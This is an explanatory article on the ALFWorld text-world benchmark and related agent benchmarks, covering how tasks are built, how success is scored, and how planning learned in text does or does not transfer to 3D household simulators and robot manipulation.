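# ALFWorld, ReAct and text-based agent benchmarks: what they test and whether planning success transfers

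## What is a text-based agent benchmark?

A text-based agent benchmark is a set of tasks in a simulated environment, called a text world, that describes its state in words and accepts typed commands. The benchmark tests an agent, which is a program (now usually a language model with some software around it) that repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action. To complete a task, the agent must get through a series of dependent steps, where an early mistake can make all the later ones fail. ALFWorld, a widely used example from 2020, consists of household chores in a simulated home. It was also one of the first benchmarks used to demonstrate ReAct, a way of prompting a language model to alternate written reasoning with actions.

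### The agent loop and the success rate

Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, in *Aligning Text and Embodied Environments for Interactive Learning*, show a short ALFWorld game in which the agent has to examine an alarm clock with a desk lamp. One turn of it goes like this:

| Part of the loop | Content |
|---|---|
| Observation | The desk holds a pen, a bowl, two alarm clocks and some other things |
| Command | take alarmclock 2 from desk 1 |
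| New observation | You pick up the alarmclock 2 from the desk 1. |
| Goal reached? | Not yet: the agent has a clock but no lamp |

The agent then goes to a side table, finds a lamp there and types "use desklamp 1". The reply is "You won!" and the game stops. The task took four commands, including the walk to the desk at the start.

An episode is one attempt at one task, from the first observation to success or the step limit. Step limits vary from study to study. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) limited episodes to 50 steps when training its own agent, while *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a suite of five families of text worlds, allowed 100.

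Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, write the loop down in the usual notation. At step $t$ the agent has a goal $g$ and a history of everything so far, $H_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$, where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ an action. Its policy $\pi$ turns these into a next action, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t, g)$. The finished episode $\tau$ earns a reward $R(\tau, g)$ of 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 if it did not. The success rate over $N$ episodes is then just the average:

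$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\tau_i, g_i)$$

This scoring ignores partial progress. An agent that finds and heats the potato but puts it on the wrong counter scores the same as one that never moves. Some studies therefore report partial credit as well. For the task of putting a hot potato on the countertop, the ALFWorld paper counts three conditions: something is hot, a potato is on the countertop, and a hot potato is on the countertop. An agent that only puts a cold potato on the countertop gets one third of the credit.

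Success rates are also less precise than the decimal places in published tables imply. ALFWorld's test set of unfamiliar rooms has 134 tasks, so each task changes the success rate by about 0.75 percentage points. If task outcomes are independent, an agent with a true success rate of 50% will score within about four points of that rate only about two-thirds of the time. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) warns that an agent's results on the same ALFWorld task can also differ substantially from run to run, though Cui and colleagues found little change when they ran each game five times and set the models' sampling randomness to zero where they could.

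The number of tries an agent gets also matters. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that succeeds 75% of the time on each try. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is $0.75^3$, or about 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries is over 98%. A reader who sees only one of these figures could misjudge how reliable the agent is.

### Acting on a partial view

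The alarm-clock game opens with a list of fourteen pieces of furniture that includes neither a clock nor a lamp. The agent has to search for them, and looking at the desk doesn't show what is on the side table. This is called partial observability because the agent sees only part of the world at a time.

*TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár et al., 2018) gives the standard formal treatment. It models a text game as a partially observable Markov decision process, which separates the true state of the game from what the player reads. The state $s_t$ holds the position and condition of every object. A command $c_t$ moves the game to a new state with probability $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, c_t)$, and another function determines which part of that state is described to the player. In the paper's example, the player finds a locked blue chest. Whether to try opening it depends on whether the player picked up a blue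 key some rooms ago, which the current description doesn't show. The reply "taken" doesn't help either, because the game gives the same reply whether the player takes a key or an apple.

An agent that reacts only to the latest observation will fail at tasks it could otherwise do. It needs to remember the relevant information from earlier steps.

### How a text world stores its rules

The program behind the text needs an exact record of what is true and what each command does. ALFWorld uses PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, for this record. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, defined the language for a planning competition, so that different planning programs could attempt the same problems. They meant it to express the "physics" of a domain: which facts can hold, which actions exist and what those actions change. They deliberately left out advice on how to reach a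 goal.

Take a closed microwave with a mug inside and the player standing next to it, a situation that Shridhar and colleagues use as their example. Four facts describe it: the player is at the microwave, the mug is in the microwave, the microwave is closed, and the microwave is a thing that opens. In simplified form, the action of opening it looks like this:

```
(:action open
  :parameters   (?r)
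  :precondition (and (at player ?r) (openable ?r) (closed ?r))
  :effect       (and (open ?r) (not (closed ?r))))
```

The precondition lists what must be true for the command to work, and the effect lists what the command changes. Any fact not listed in the effect stays the same, so the mug is still in the microwave after the door opens. A text generator then fills in a template, and the agent reads that it has opened the microwave and sees a mug, but never reads the four facts themselves. If the agent repeats the command while the door is open, the precondition fails and the reply is "Nothing happens."

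This is convenient for experimenters because the program can check success against the stored facts, without a human judge. A designer can also change how the house works by editing a line or two.

### What surrounds the model

A language model can play such a game without any training on it, because the instructions can go in its prompt. The prompt often also contains exemplars, which are solved examples for the model to follow. An exemplar for the alarm-clock task might reproduce the whole four-command game, which would show the model the exact form of the commands, the need to search, and that the lamp comes after the clock. Cui and colleagues supply no exemplars. They instruct the model to finish the game with the highest score, to reply with one short phrase, and to try "help" when stuck. A score obtained this way measures something different from a score obtained with exemplars, even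 on the same game.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that some developers use "harness" for everything except the model, while others use it only for the part that runs the loop and call the prompt and tool descriptions the "scaffold." The broad sense is more useful for reading benchmark results, because any of these parts can change a score. Anthropic describes a test of an agent as a test of "the harness and the model working together."

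An agent's score can depend heavily on parts other than the model. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) built agents from interchangeable parts and tested them on tasks including a simulated courier job, scored by profit per hour. With GPT-5 mini as the model and ReAct as the reasoning method, replacing a basic memory with a more structured one raised average hourly profit from 8.54 to 30.67. The same change had a smaller and less consistent effect on an agent with a different reasoning method. The size of the gain may also differ in ALFWorld, where the tasks are household chores.

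### From text games and 3D houses to ALFWorld

ALFWorld builds on two earlier projects. One of them, TextWorld from Microsoft Research, was inspired by commercial text adventures such as *Zork* (1980), in which the player explores by typing commands like "open mailbox". In 2018, these hand-written games were too hard for learning algorithms because they were long, rarely rewarded the player, and accepted only a tiny fraction of the sentences a player might type. Côté and colleagues therefore built TextWorld to generate games. It lays out rooms, fills them with objects, sets a quest that the player can complete, and writes the descriptions from a grammar. A researcher can ask for one room and two objects or for a large map and a long quest, and can train an agent on one set of games and test it on another.

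*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) approaches household tasks from robotics. It uses AI2-THOR, a 3D simulator of indoor rooms, and contains 25,743 written directives for 8,055 demonstrations in 120 rooms. An agent sees through a camera and has 13 actions, mostly small ones such as moving ahead, turning or looking down. To pick something up, it must mark the pixels where the object appears. A demonstration takes 50 actions on average. A planner produced the demonstrations using PDDL rules and the location of every object, information the tested agents did not have. The first baseline, a neural network of a type then common in navigation research, completed fewer than 5% of tasks.

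ALFWorld joined the two by building a text version of ALFRED's rooms with TextWorld's engine.

### Why replace pictures and motors with words?

One reason for using text was speed. In a training comparison by Shridhar and colleagues, the text version ran 6.1 episodes a second, compared with 0.9 in the 3D simulator, which has to render images and compute physics. Text also reduced hardware demands, because the games ran on ordinary processors while each running copy of the simulator took up graphics memory. According to the installation notes published with the *ALFWorld* code, the 3D version still needs a machine with a graphics processor when run on a cloud server, and users can install the text version by itself.

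The speed argument has weakened. It dates from when agents were small networks that needed tens of thousands of training episodes. When the agent is a large language model, most of the running time goes to generating text, as Cui and colleagues point out, so a faster simulator saves little time.

The reason that has held up better is that text tests an agent's decisions largely separately from its perception and movement. Côté and colleagues observe that language abstracts away physical processes, so a player can learn that an open door leads to the next room without learning to turn a knob. In ALFWorld, "heat" is one text command, while the simulated robot has to put the object in the microwave and switch it on. An agent may fail in the 3D house because of a bad plan, a misidentified mug or a collision with a table. Text removes most of the causes unrelated to planning, so a failure is stronger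 evidence of a bad decision. However, success in text is not evidence that the agent can handle the parts of the task that the designers took out.

### Four kinds of transfer

Transfer means that success in one setting carries over to another without training for the second. People in this field use the word for at least four different things. Each changes something that the others keep the same, so success at one does not imply success at the next.

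One kind of transfer is **to a new room or object**. For example, an agent that has learned to heat a mug in one kitchen must heat a potato in a kitchen it has never visited. The commands and their effects are the same, and only the layout and contents differ. ALFRED tests for this by keeping some rooms out of training, four for validation and eight for the final test. This method works well when the experimenter controls the agent's training data. It is less reliable with a general-purpose language model, whose training text may have included the benchmark. Cui and colleagues think this is likely for many of the models they tested.

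When an agent moves from text to a physics simulator, the task and the room can stay the same, but an action that worked in text may fail. Suppose the agent decides to put a large pot in the microwave. The command succeeds in the text version because its rules don't account for size, but in the simulator the pot may not fit. Shridhar and colleagues give this example of the gap between their two worlds. Skill at finding pots in unfamiliar kitchens doesn't help close that gap.

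One kind of transfer is to another fixed-rule world, where the effects of actions stay the same throughout and the agent cannot change them. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text world of elementary-school science tasks, are both fixed-rule worlds. In ScienceWorld, the agent can heat things with the oven in the kitchen or a blast furnace in the workshop, and on some tasks a wrong move can make the goal unreachable. A routine for heating a potato in ALFWorld accounts for neither the choice of heat source nor the risk of an irreversible mistake. Cui and colleagues found very uneven results across fixed-rule worlds. With the same bare prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 95.5 out of 100 on TextWorld's cooking games, 75.0 on ALFWorld and 9.5 on a collection of text adventures written for human players. Newer models are now available, and the 100-step limit made part of the score in those adventures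 unattainable, but far too little to explain the gap.

Training an agent in one environment often helps it in others. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports gains in most unfamiliar environments after reinforcement learning in a single one. It also reports some losses and a significant performance gap between the training environment and the others.

One kind of transfer is to a world with altered or rewritable rules, where the designers have changed the effects of actions from what the agent learned or would expect. Suppose that the microwave now chills food and the fridge heats it. The house looks the same and accepts the same commands, but an agent that relies on what it knows about kitchens will chill a potato it was told to heat. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes roughly this distinction. It classes ALFWorld and ScienceWorld as static worlds that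 largely match what a language model already believes, and separates them from a grid world whose dynamics change without notice. An agent can do very well in the static worlds without checking its beliefs. Ye and colleagues call the resulting habit premature exploitation, meaning that the agent commits to a plan from prior knowledge before it has found out how the particular environment works.

A rewritable-rule world goes further: the agent can change what objects do, and may have to in order to succeed. For example, a house might have no microwave, an ordinary cold fridge, and a command that lets the agent change what the fridge does to food. The agent could then heat a potato only by turning the fridge into a heater. In PDDL terms, one action edits the effect of another, so the rules become part of the state the agent has to plan over. An agent that relied on habits that work well in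 ALFWorld would keep searching for a microwave until it ran out of steps.

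## How is ALFWorld built, and what does solving a task require?

Each text game that Shridhar and colleagues built for ALFWorld has a counterpart in the 3D simulator with the same furniture, objects and goal. In most games the agent has to find an object whose location it doesn't know and put it somewhere, often after cleaning, heating or cooling it.

### From a 3D room to a text game

The conversion starts with one of ALFRED's 120 rooms, which are split evenly among kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. Each room has fixed furniture and appliances, called receptacles because they can hold things, and a changing set of portable objects such as apples and mugs.

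ALFWorld records the room as a list of PDDL facts. Every game uses the same PDDL rules for actions, and only the facts and the goal differ.

TextWorld's engine then runs the game. Inside it, a general-purpose planning program called Fast Downward keeps the list of facts up to date.

Finally, the engine describes the result with a template that fits the situation. An agent that walks to a countertop reads a list of what is on it, but at a closed fridge it reads only that the fridge is closed. Numbers distinguish objects of the same kind, so a kitchen can have a "potato 1" and a "potato 2".

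As in the alarm-clock game, the opening text names every receptacle in the room but none of the portable objects.

### Nine commands

The ALFWorld paper lists nine commands. *Code Models are Zero-shot Precondition Reasoners* (Logeswaran, Sohn and colleagues, 2023) rewrites the commands' PDDL preconditions as short, readable Python checks. The table gives the main ones.

| Command | Main requirement | Effect |
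|---|---|---|
| go to (receptacle) | It is in the room | The agent is there and sees the contents, unless it is closed |
| open (receptacle) | It is closed | The agent sees what is inside |
| close (receptacle) | It is open | It is closed again |
| take (object) from (receptacle) | The agent's hands are empty | The agent holds the object |
| put (object) in/on (receptacle) | The agent holds the object | The object is in or on the receptacle |
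| toggle (object) | The object is in view | A lamp comes on |
| clean (object) with (receptacle) | The agent holds it and uses a sink | The object is clean |
| heat (object) with (receptacle) | The agent holds it and uses a microwave | The object is hot |
| cool (object) with (receptacle) | The agent holds it and uses a fridge | The object is cool |

The game also accepts a few commands that only provide information, such as "inventory", which lists what the agent is holding. The wording of some commands has changed over time. In the alarm-clock game, the agent typed "use" rather than "toggle" to switch on the lamp, and *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) tells the model in a prompt to type "move (object) to (receptacle)" because "put" no longer works. An agent that copies an example written for the older version would fail at the last step of nearly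 every task.

The agent doesn't have to open the microwave or fridge before using it to heat or cool something, according to the instructions in *StateFlow* (2024). Similar instructions in *O3D* (2023) add that the microwave can heat any object and that an agent can put things on an occupied receptacle.

### Six task types and two test sets

ALFWorld uses six types of task from ALFRED and leaves out those that involve slicing food or carrying things in a portable container such as a bowl. Each type has two goal templates, and each game uses one at random.

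| Task type | Example of a goal template | Training | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | put some (object) on (receptacle) | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in light | examine the (object) with the (lamp) | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean and place | put a clean (object) in (receptacle) | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat and place | put a hot (object) in (receptacle) | 459 | 16 | 23 |
| Cool and place | put a cool (object) in (receptacle) | 533 | 25 | 21 |
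| Pick two and place | put two (object) in (receptacle) | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

The 140 "seen" tasks repeat combinations of task type, object, destination and room from training, but with objects in different places or quantities. The 134 "unseen" tasks take place in rooms that never appear in training, with different receptacles and layouts.

In text, an "unseen" room differs from the training rooms mainly in which receptacles it has and what they contain. The task types, goal templates, commands and effects are the same as in training, and the pairing of object and destination may be familiar too. The new layout matters little because "go to" takes the agent to any receptacle in one step. Unseen rooms aren't always harder. For example, the agent that Shridhar and colleagues trained solved a larger share of cooling tasks in unseen rooms than in seen ones.

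The two labels also mean little for a language model that has not trained on the 3,553 training tasks.

Scores for a single task type are even less precise than overall scores. The unseen rooms have only 17 pick-two tasks, so one more or one fewer success changes the rate by almost six percentage points.

### One heating task from start to finish

The goal in this example ("heat some apple and put it in sidetable") and the furniture (a kitchen with 29 receptacles) come from a game in *SAPO* (2026). The rest is an invented but typical playthrough, with shortened replies.

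| | Command | Reply | What the step tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to countertop 1 | You see a bread 1, a knife 1 and a mug 1. | Guessing where an apple is likely to be |
| 2 | go to diningtable 1 | You see a plate 1 and an egg 1. | Searching in order: moving on to the next likely place |
| 3 | go to fridge 1 | The fridge 1 is closed. | Tracking what it has seen: not returning to the countertop |
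| 4 | open fridge 1 | You see an apple 1 and a potato 1. | Realizing that a closed receptacle may hold the object |
| 5 | take apple 1 from fridge 1 | You pick up the apple 1. | Choosing the object the goal names |
| 6 | go to microwave 1 | The microwave 1 is closed. | Ordering subgoals: heating comes before placing |
| 7 | heat apple 1 with microwave 1 | You heat the apple 1. | Using the right appliance |
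| 8 | go to sidetable 1 | You see nothing. | Remembering the destination |
| 9 | put apple 1 in/on sidetable 1 | You won! | Finishing the task |

The order of subgoals is the easiest part to learn because it is the same in every heating task. Shridhar and colleagues wrote a rule-based expert program to produce training examples, and its plan for heating tasks has six steps: find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object, find the destination and put the object there. They describe writing such a program as relatively straightforward. An agent that knows this routine only has to search well to solve every task in the category.

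The agent can also recover from doing things in the wrong order. If it puts the cold apple on the side table first, it can pick the apple up again and take it to the microwave. Cui and colleagues note that ALFWorld has no dead states, meaning situations from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, so a mistake only uses up steps.

Search accounts for most of the difference between a short game and a long one. In the 12 ALFWorld games that Cui and colleagues use, a walkthrough that goes straight to the right objects takes 5.83 commands on average. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) note in *ReAct* that a game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps. Logeswaran and colleagues reproduce a demonstration of a bathroom game in which the task is to put a spray bottle on the garbage can. The demonstration opens and closes three empty drawers and checks the countertop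 before finding the bottle on the toilet. It takes 14 commands, while a player who knew where the bottle was would have needed only four.

Memory matters more in the pick-two tasks, because an agent that remembers seeing a second pencil while looking for the first can go straight back to it instead of searching again.

### How much does household knowledge help?

In the 29-receptacle kitchen, 13 receptacles are open surfaces such as countertops and stove burners, and the agent can check each with one command. Suppose the other 16 (the cabinets, drawers, fridge and microwave) are closed, so that each takes two commands, one to go there and one to open it. Checking all 29 then takes $C = 13 + 2 \times 16 = 45$ commands.

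Consider an agent that searches in random order but never checks the same place twice. Each empty place has an even chance of coming before the apple's. The agent can therefore expect to pay half the cost of all the other places, plus the cost $c$ of the place where the apple is:

$$\text{expected search cost} = c + \frac{C - c}{2} = \frac{C + c}{2} \approx 23$$

Now suppose the agent knows something about kitchens and first checks the two countertops, the two dining tables, the sink and the fridge. For this example, we assume an 80% chance that the apple is in one of these six places, each equally likely. If it is, the agent needs about four commands to find it. If not, the agent needs about 27, because it uses seven commands before starting on the rest of the room. The average is $0.8 \times 4.1 + 0.2 \times 26.8 \approx 9$ commands.

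The table also includes an agent that picks a place at random each time and keeps no record of where it has been. After finding the apple, every agent needs five more commands to finish the task.

| Search method | Average commands to find the apple | Average for the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with no memory | 37 | 42 |
| Random, without repeats | 23 | 28 |
| Likely places first, without repeats | 9 | 14 |

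Memory reduces the number of commands by 14 on average, and household knowledge reduces it by another 14. When the apple is in an unlikely place, the knowledgeable agent takes only three or four more commands than the random one.

The effect on the success rate depends on the step limit. With a limit of 50, the forgetful agent would run out of steps in roughly three attempts out of ten. The random searcher that remembers would always finish, since its worst case is 45 commands of searching plus the final five, but in that case a single mistyped command would make it fail. The knowledgeable agent has the same worst case but rarely comes near it.

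Larger kitchens make good guesses more important. *Act More, Decide Less* (2026) includes a game with 35 receptacles where the agent must put a cool tomato in the microwave. If every cabinet, drawer and appliance door is closed, a full search takes 59 commands, which exceeds the limit before the agent has picked anything up. The agent guesses countertop 2 and finds the tomato immediately.

A sensible guess about where an object is can also be wrong. In a game from *Tracking the Moving Frontier* (2026), the agent reasons that an apple is probably in a cabinet or on a countertop, goes to the countertop, finds cutlery, mugs and bottles but no apple, and has to guess again. *ExpeL* (2023) lists advice that an agent extracted from its experience of ALFWorld, and much of it is about this situation. One piece of advice is to move on to the next likely place without assuming the object is there.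 Another is that a pan is more likely to be on a stove burner or countertop than in a cabinet or drawer.

### "Nothing happens"

ALFWorld replies "Nothing happens" to almost every command that fails. Suppose the agent in the example were still holding the egg from the dining table when it typed "take apple 1 from fridge 1". The command would fail because an agent can hold only one object at a time, but the agent would get the same reply if it had misspelled the command, named an object that isn't there, or forgotten to walk to the fridge.

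Together, these two quirks cause many failures. Cui and colleagues found that the most common failure of this kind, even among the best agents they examined, was to pick up something loosely related to the task and then fail to put it down before trying to take the object they needed. The rule appears in neither the opening text nor the error message, and it doesn't apply in a real kitchen, where a person could pick up the second object with their other hand.

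An agent can work out why a command failed by testing one explanation at a time. Typing "inventory" would show that it is carrying the egg, and putting the egg down would solve the problem. Repeating the failed command gives the same reply every time. Shridhar and colleagues saw their agent get stuck this way and had it try differently worded commands after a failure.

The rule that an agent can carry only one object is easier to learn from successful examples than from the error message. Logeswaran and colleagues gave code-writing models two solved games per task type, written as programs, and asked them to infer the preconditions of each command. Their published example correctly requires empty hands for "take". However, the programs stored whatever the agent was carrying as a single item, which was a strong hint about the rule.

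They then used the inferred preconditions to filter out invalid commands before they reached the game. This raised the success rate of an agent that wrote only commands from 6% to 23%. For an agent that also wrote its reasoning, the share of commands that met the preconditions rose from 81% to 96%, but the success rate rose only from 44% to 48%, which could be chance on 134 tasks. These were small models from 2023, but the second result suggests that most of that agent's failures were caused by something other than invalid commands, such as poor search.

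Some harnesses list all currently valid commands at every step, as in the *SAPO* game. When the agent is already holding something, the list has no "take" commands, so the agent can avoid trying to take a second object without understanding why that would fail. Shridhar and colleagues provide this list in the text version but not in the simulator. They first trained agents with the list but stopped because the agents memorized the training games without learning preconditions or common sense. ALFWorld scores are therefore hard to compare if only one agent had the list.

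### What the text version tests and what it leaves out

| Ability | Tested? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing where household objects are | Yes | The opening text doesn't give their locations |
| Searching in order and remembering what it has seen | Yes | The agent sees one receptacle at a time and has limited steps |
| Ordering subgoals | Partly | There are only six task types, each with a short, fixed routine |
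| Working out why a command failed | Partly | The error message is uninformative, but some harnesses list the valid commands |
| Understanding freely worded requests | Hardly | Goals follow 12 templates |
| Recognizing objects by sight | No | The text names every visible object |
| Moving around and handling objects | No | One command replaces many small movements |
| Judging whether an object fits | No | The text rules ignore size |
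| Avoiding irreversible mistakes | No | The agent can always recover |
| Learning new effects of actions | No | Effects are the same in every game |

The usual text benchmark uses goals written from templates. Shridhar and colleagues ran a separate test with goals that people wrote in their own words, which contained 66 verbs and 189 nouns that the templates don't use.

Actions have the same fixed effects in all six task types, which limits the test in another way. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* that the tasks share the same dynamics and up to 80% of their actions. An agent that has learned to search for, carry and place objects in one type of task can reuse most of those skills in the others.

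ALFWorld's rules are consistent even where they differ from a real kitchen. *StateAct* (2024) includes a game with the goal "put a hot apple in fridge". A real apple would cool in the fridge, but in ALFWorld an object becomes cool only through the "cool" command, so the agent can win by heating the apple and putting it in the fridge.

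## Do plans learned in text work in the simulated house?

Some plans learned in text do work in the simulated house. Shridhar and colleagues built ALFWorld to test whether an agent could learn household tasks in text and then carry them out in the 3D simulator without further training. Their agent solved 35% of tasks in unseen rooms in the text version but only 10% in the simulator. With perfect vision and navigation it solved 26%, so errors in vision and navigation caused much of the loss but not all of it. Language models have since become much better planners in household simulators. Most are still worse at controlling a robot arm than at planning, although the best models of 2026 can control one to some extent.

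### BUTLER's three parts

Shridhar and colleagues called their agent BUTLER (Building Understanding in Textworld via Language for Embodied Reasoning). Only one of its three parts makes plans.

The text policy reads the goal, the opening list of receptacles and the current observation, then writes the next command word by word. It keeps a running summary of the episode and a list of the five latest distinct observations. It is a small neural network trained only for this task, and ReAct later used it as a baseline.

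The vision module turns camera images into the kind of text the policy was trained on. An object detector outlines and labels the objects in view, and a template puts the labels into a sentence, such as "On countertop 1, you see a mug 1 and an apple 1." The researchers tuned the detector on 50,000 images from the training rooms.

The controller turns each command into small movements. For "go to fridge 1", it finds the shortest path on a map and converts the path into steps and turns. For "take apple 1", it tells the simulator to pick up the object at the pixels the detector has marked. The map is supplied in advance and includes the position of every receptacle, so BUTLER never had to navigate an unmapped room. The researchers acknowledge that having this map is a strong assumption.

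Putting text between the camera and the policy seems to have helped. ALFWorld tested two versions of the policy that took image features instead of sentences, and neither completed more than 12% of tasks in seen rooms or 6% in unseen ones. BUTLER, which used sentences, completed 19% and 10%.

### Learning from an expert's corrections

The researchers first tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for completing a task. This failed because an untrained agent almost never produces a valid command. They estimated the chance of randomly generating a suitable ten-token command as about $7 \times 10^{-44}$.

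The agent then learned by imitating the rule-based expert. The simplest method is to train only on recordings of the expert's games, but the expert never picks up the wrong object, so the recordings contain no examples of how to recover from that mistake.

DAgger, a training method from 2011, addresses this problem by collecting examples while the agent plays:

1. The agent and the expert share control of a training game.
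2. At each step, the expert supplies the command it would choose in that situation, whoever is in control.
3. The situation and the expert's command go into a growing store of examples.
4. The agent trains on samples from the store to reproduce the expert's commands.

The expert's share of control fell steadily from 100% to 1% over 50,000 episodes. By the end, most new examples came from situations created by the agent's own actions, including its mistakes.

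In the text version, in rooms seen during training, an agent trained on recorded demonstrations solved 10% of tasks and one trained with DAgger solved 19%. Letting the DAgger agent try other wordings after a failed command raised its success rate to 40%, a larger gain than the change of training method produced.

### What the simulator cost

In the main transfer test, agents trained in text on all six task types acted in the simulator. The second row of the table shows results for an agent that was given the true identity of every object in view and teleported between locations.

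| Test | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text version | 40% | 35% |
| Simulator, perfect vision and navigation | 37% | 26% |
| Simulator, BUTLER's own vision and navigation | 19% | 10% |
| Simulator, own vision and navigation, human-written goals | 8% | 3% |

In unseen rooms, the success rate was 25 points lower in the ordinary simulator test than in the text version. Perfect vision and navigation recovered 16 of those points, a reasonable estimate of the loss caused by the detector and controller. The other nine points were lost even though the agent identified every object correctly and never had to walk. In seen rooms, perfect vision and navigation recovered 18 points, and three were still lost.

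The most obvious cause of the remaining loss is physics that the text leaves out, such as whether a pot fits in a microwave. An agent that teleports and has perfect detection can't collide with anything or misidentify objects, so those two causes, which Shridhar and colleagues also cite, can't explain its loss. Some of the loss may not be real, because the researchers trained each agent eight times and picked the run with the best text score on the same set of tasks. The text scores therefore probably include some luck that didn't carry over. The three-point loss in seen rooms is only about four tasks.

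It would be easy to conclude from this table that perception and movement were the main problem. The researchers also trained a separate agent for each task type, though, and those agents give a different picture. These are their success rates in unseen rooms:

| Task type | Text | Simulator, perfect vision and navigation | Simulator, own vision and navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 50% | 31% | 24% |
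| Examine in light | 39% | 12% | 0% |
| Clean and place | 74% | 41% | 22% |
| Heat and place | 83% | 60% | 16% |
| Cool and place | 91% | 27% | 19% |
| Pick two and place | 65% | 29% | 8% |

For every task type except heating, the success rate fell more between the first two columns than between the last two. The cooling agent's rate fell 64 points before it had to see or navigate for itself. Lucky selection matters more in small sets, and there are only 21 cooling tasks in unseen rooms, but luck is unlikely to explain a fall that large. The agent trained on all types may have lost less because it was already failing most tasks in text, and the ones it could solve may have been the physically simple ones.

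The ALFWorld paper doesn't count failures by cause, so it's unclear how many are due to the simulator's physics. It does report that experts acting in the simulator often fail because an action is physically impossible or has an unpredictable result. In the text version, a command always works if its preconditions are met.

Human-written goals lowered the success rate further, since BUTLER had trained only on goals written from templates. The drop varied by task. The cleaning agent solved 22% of tasks in unseen rooms with either kind of goal, and the agent for examining objects under a lamp solved none with either.

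### Is it better to train in the simulator from the start?

An agent trained in the simulator would at least encounter the physics that text omits. Shridhar and colleagues compared three agents, each trained for 50,000 episodes: one in text, one in the simulator, and one that switched between them, spending 75% of its episodes in text. They tested all three in the simulator with perfect vision and navigation.

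| Training | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms | Episodes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 27.1% | 34.3% | 6.1 |
| Simulator only | 33.6% | 23.1% | 0.9 |
| Mixed | 21.4% | 23.1% | 0.7 |

The text-trained agent did better than the simulator-trained agent in unseen rooms but worse in seen ones, and it trained about seven times faster. The researchers suggest that text let the agent concentrate on learning the tasks, because neither it nor the expert kept failing for physical reasons. The simulator-trained agent quickly overfitted to the rooms it had practiced in. Training in both text and the simulator didn't combine the advantages of each.

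The agent trained in text completed about 15 more of the 134 tasks in unseen rooms than the agent trained in the simulator, and about nine fewer of the 140 in seen rooms. The loss in seen rooms could easily be chance. The gain in unseen rooms is less likely to be, but it isn't overwhelming evidence. The comparison favors simulator training in one way, because both agents got the same number of episodes, and the text agent could have practiced seven times as much in the same amount of time.

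The 34.3% here and the 26% in the transfer test both describe text-trained agents with perfect vision and navigation in unseen rooms. They differ partly because the training comparison reports the highest score each agent reached on each set of rooms, while the transfer test uses the runs that scored best in text. The numbers can therefore be compared only within each experiment.

### Language models in household simulators

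BUTLER had to learn from scratch to put an apple in the microwave before putting it on the table. A large language model can already put these steps in order, so more recent studies usually skip the training and prompt the model to plan directly in a simulator.

*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models that accept both text and images. It separates high-level actions, such as "find an apple", which software breaks down into turns and steps, from low-level ones. A low-level action for a robot arm is a list of seven numbers that set the gripper's position, its orientation, and whether it is open. Of the two high-level tests, EB-ALFRED uses ALFRED's tasks and simulator, while EB-Habitat uses a different household simulator and makes the robot visit furniture to find things.

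Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the high-level tests, solving 64.0% of tasks in EB-ALFRED and 68.0% in EB-Habitat. GPT-4o did best on low-level actions, with 57.7% on navigation and 28.9% on manipulation with a robot arm.

Removing the images showed that the high-level tests are close to a text game. GPT-4o scored 58.0% on EB-ALFRED without images, slightly higher than the 56.3% it scored with them. The list of available actions and the written feedback were apparently enough. On navigation, removing the images cut its success rate from 57.7% to 17.4%. A good score on EB-ALFRED is therefore evidence that a model's plans work under the simulator's rules, but only weak evidence that the model can use visual input.

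Newer models have improved at both levels. In *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the same four tests. Claude 4.6 solved 81% of EB-ALFRED and 37% of the manipulation tasks. They then gave the models access to more than 100 specialized programs for jobs such as recognizing objects and keeping track of the scene. The average success rate rose by 31 points on EB-ALFRED and 36 on navigation, but by only seven on manipulation. The two studies' scores aren't exactly comparable, since GPT-4o's score on EB-ALFRED was different in this one, at 48%.

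*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compared ten models on 157 planning tasks and 182 manipulation tasks, giving each model one attempt per task. The planning tasks include science experiments and navigation as well as chores. The table shows some of these results alongside the earlier ones.

| Study | Model | Planning | Manipulation |
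|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (EB-ALFRED) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | 25.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues (EB-ALFRED) | Claude 4.6 | 81% | 37% |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Fable 5.1 | 63.7% | 24.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.4% | 47.8% |

Planning scores are higher than manipulation scores in every row, but the gap varies widely. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of the ten models at manipulation but well behind the leaders at planning. We therefore can't predict much about how well a model will control an arm from how well it plans.

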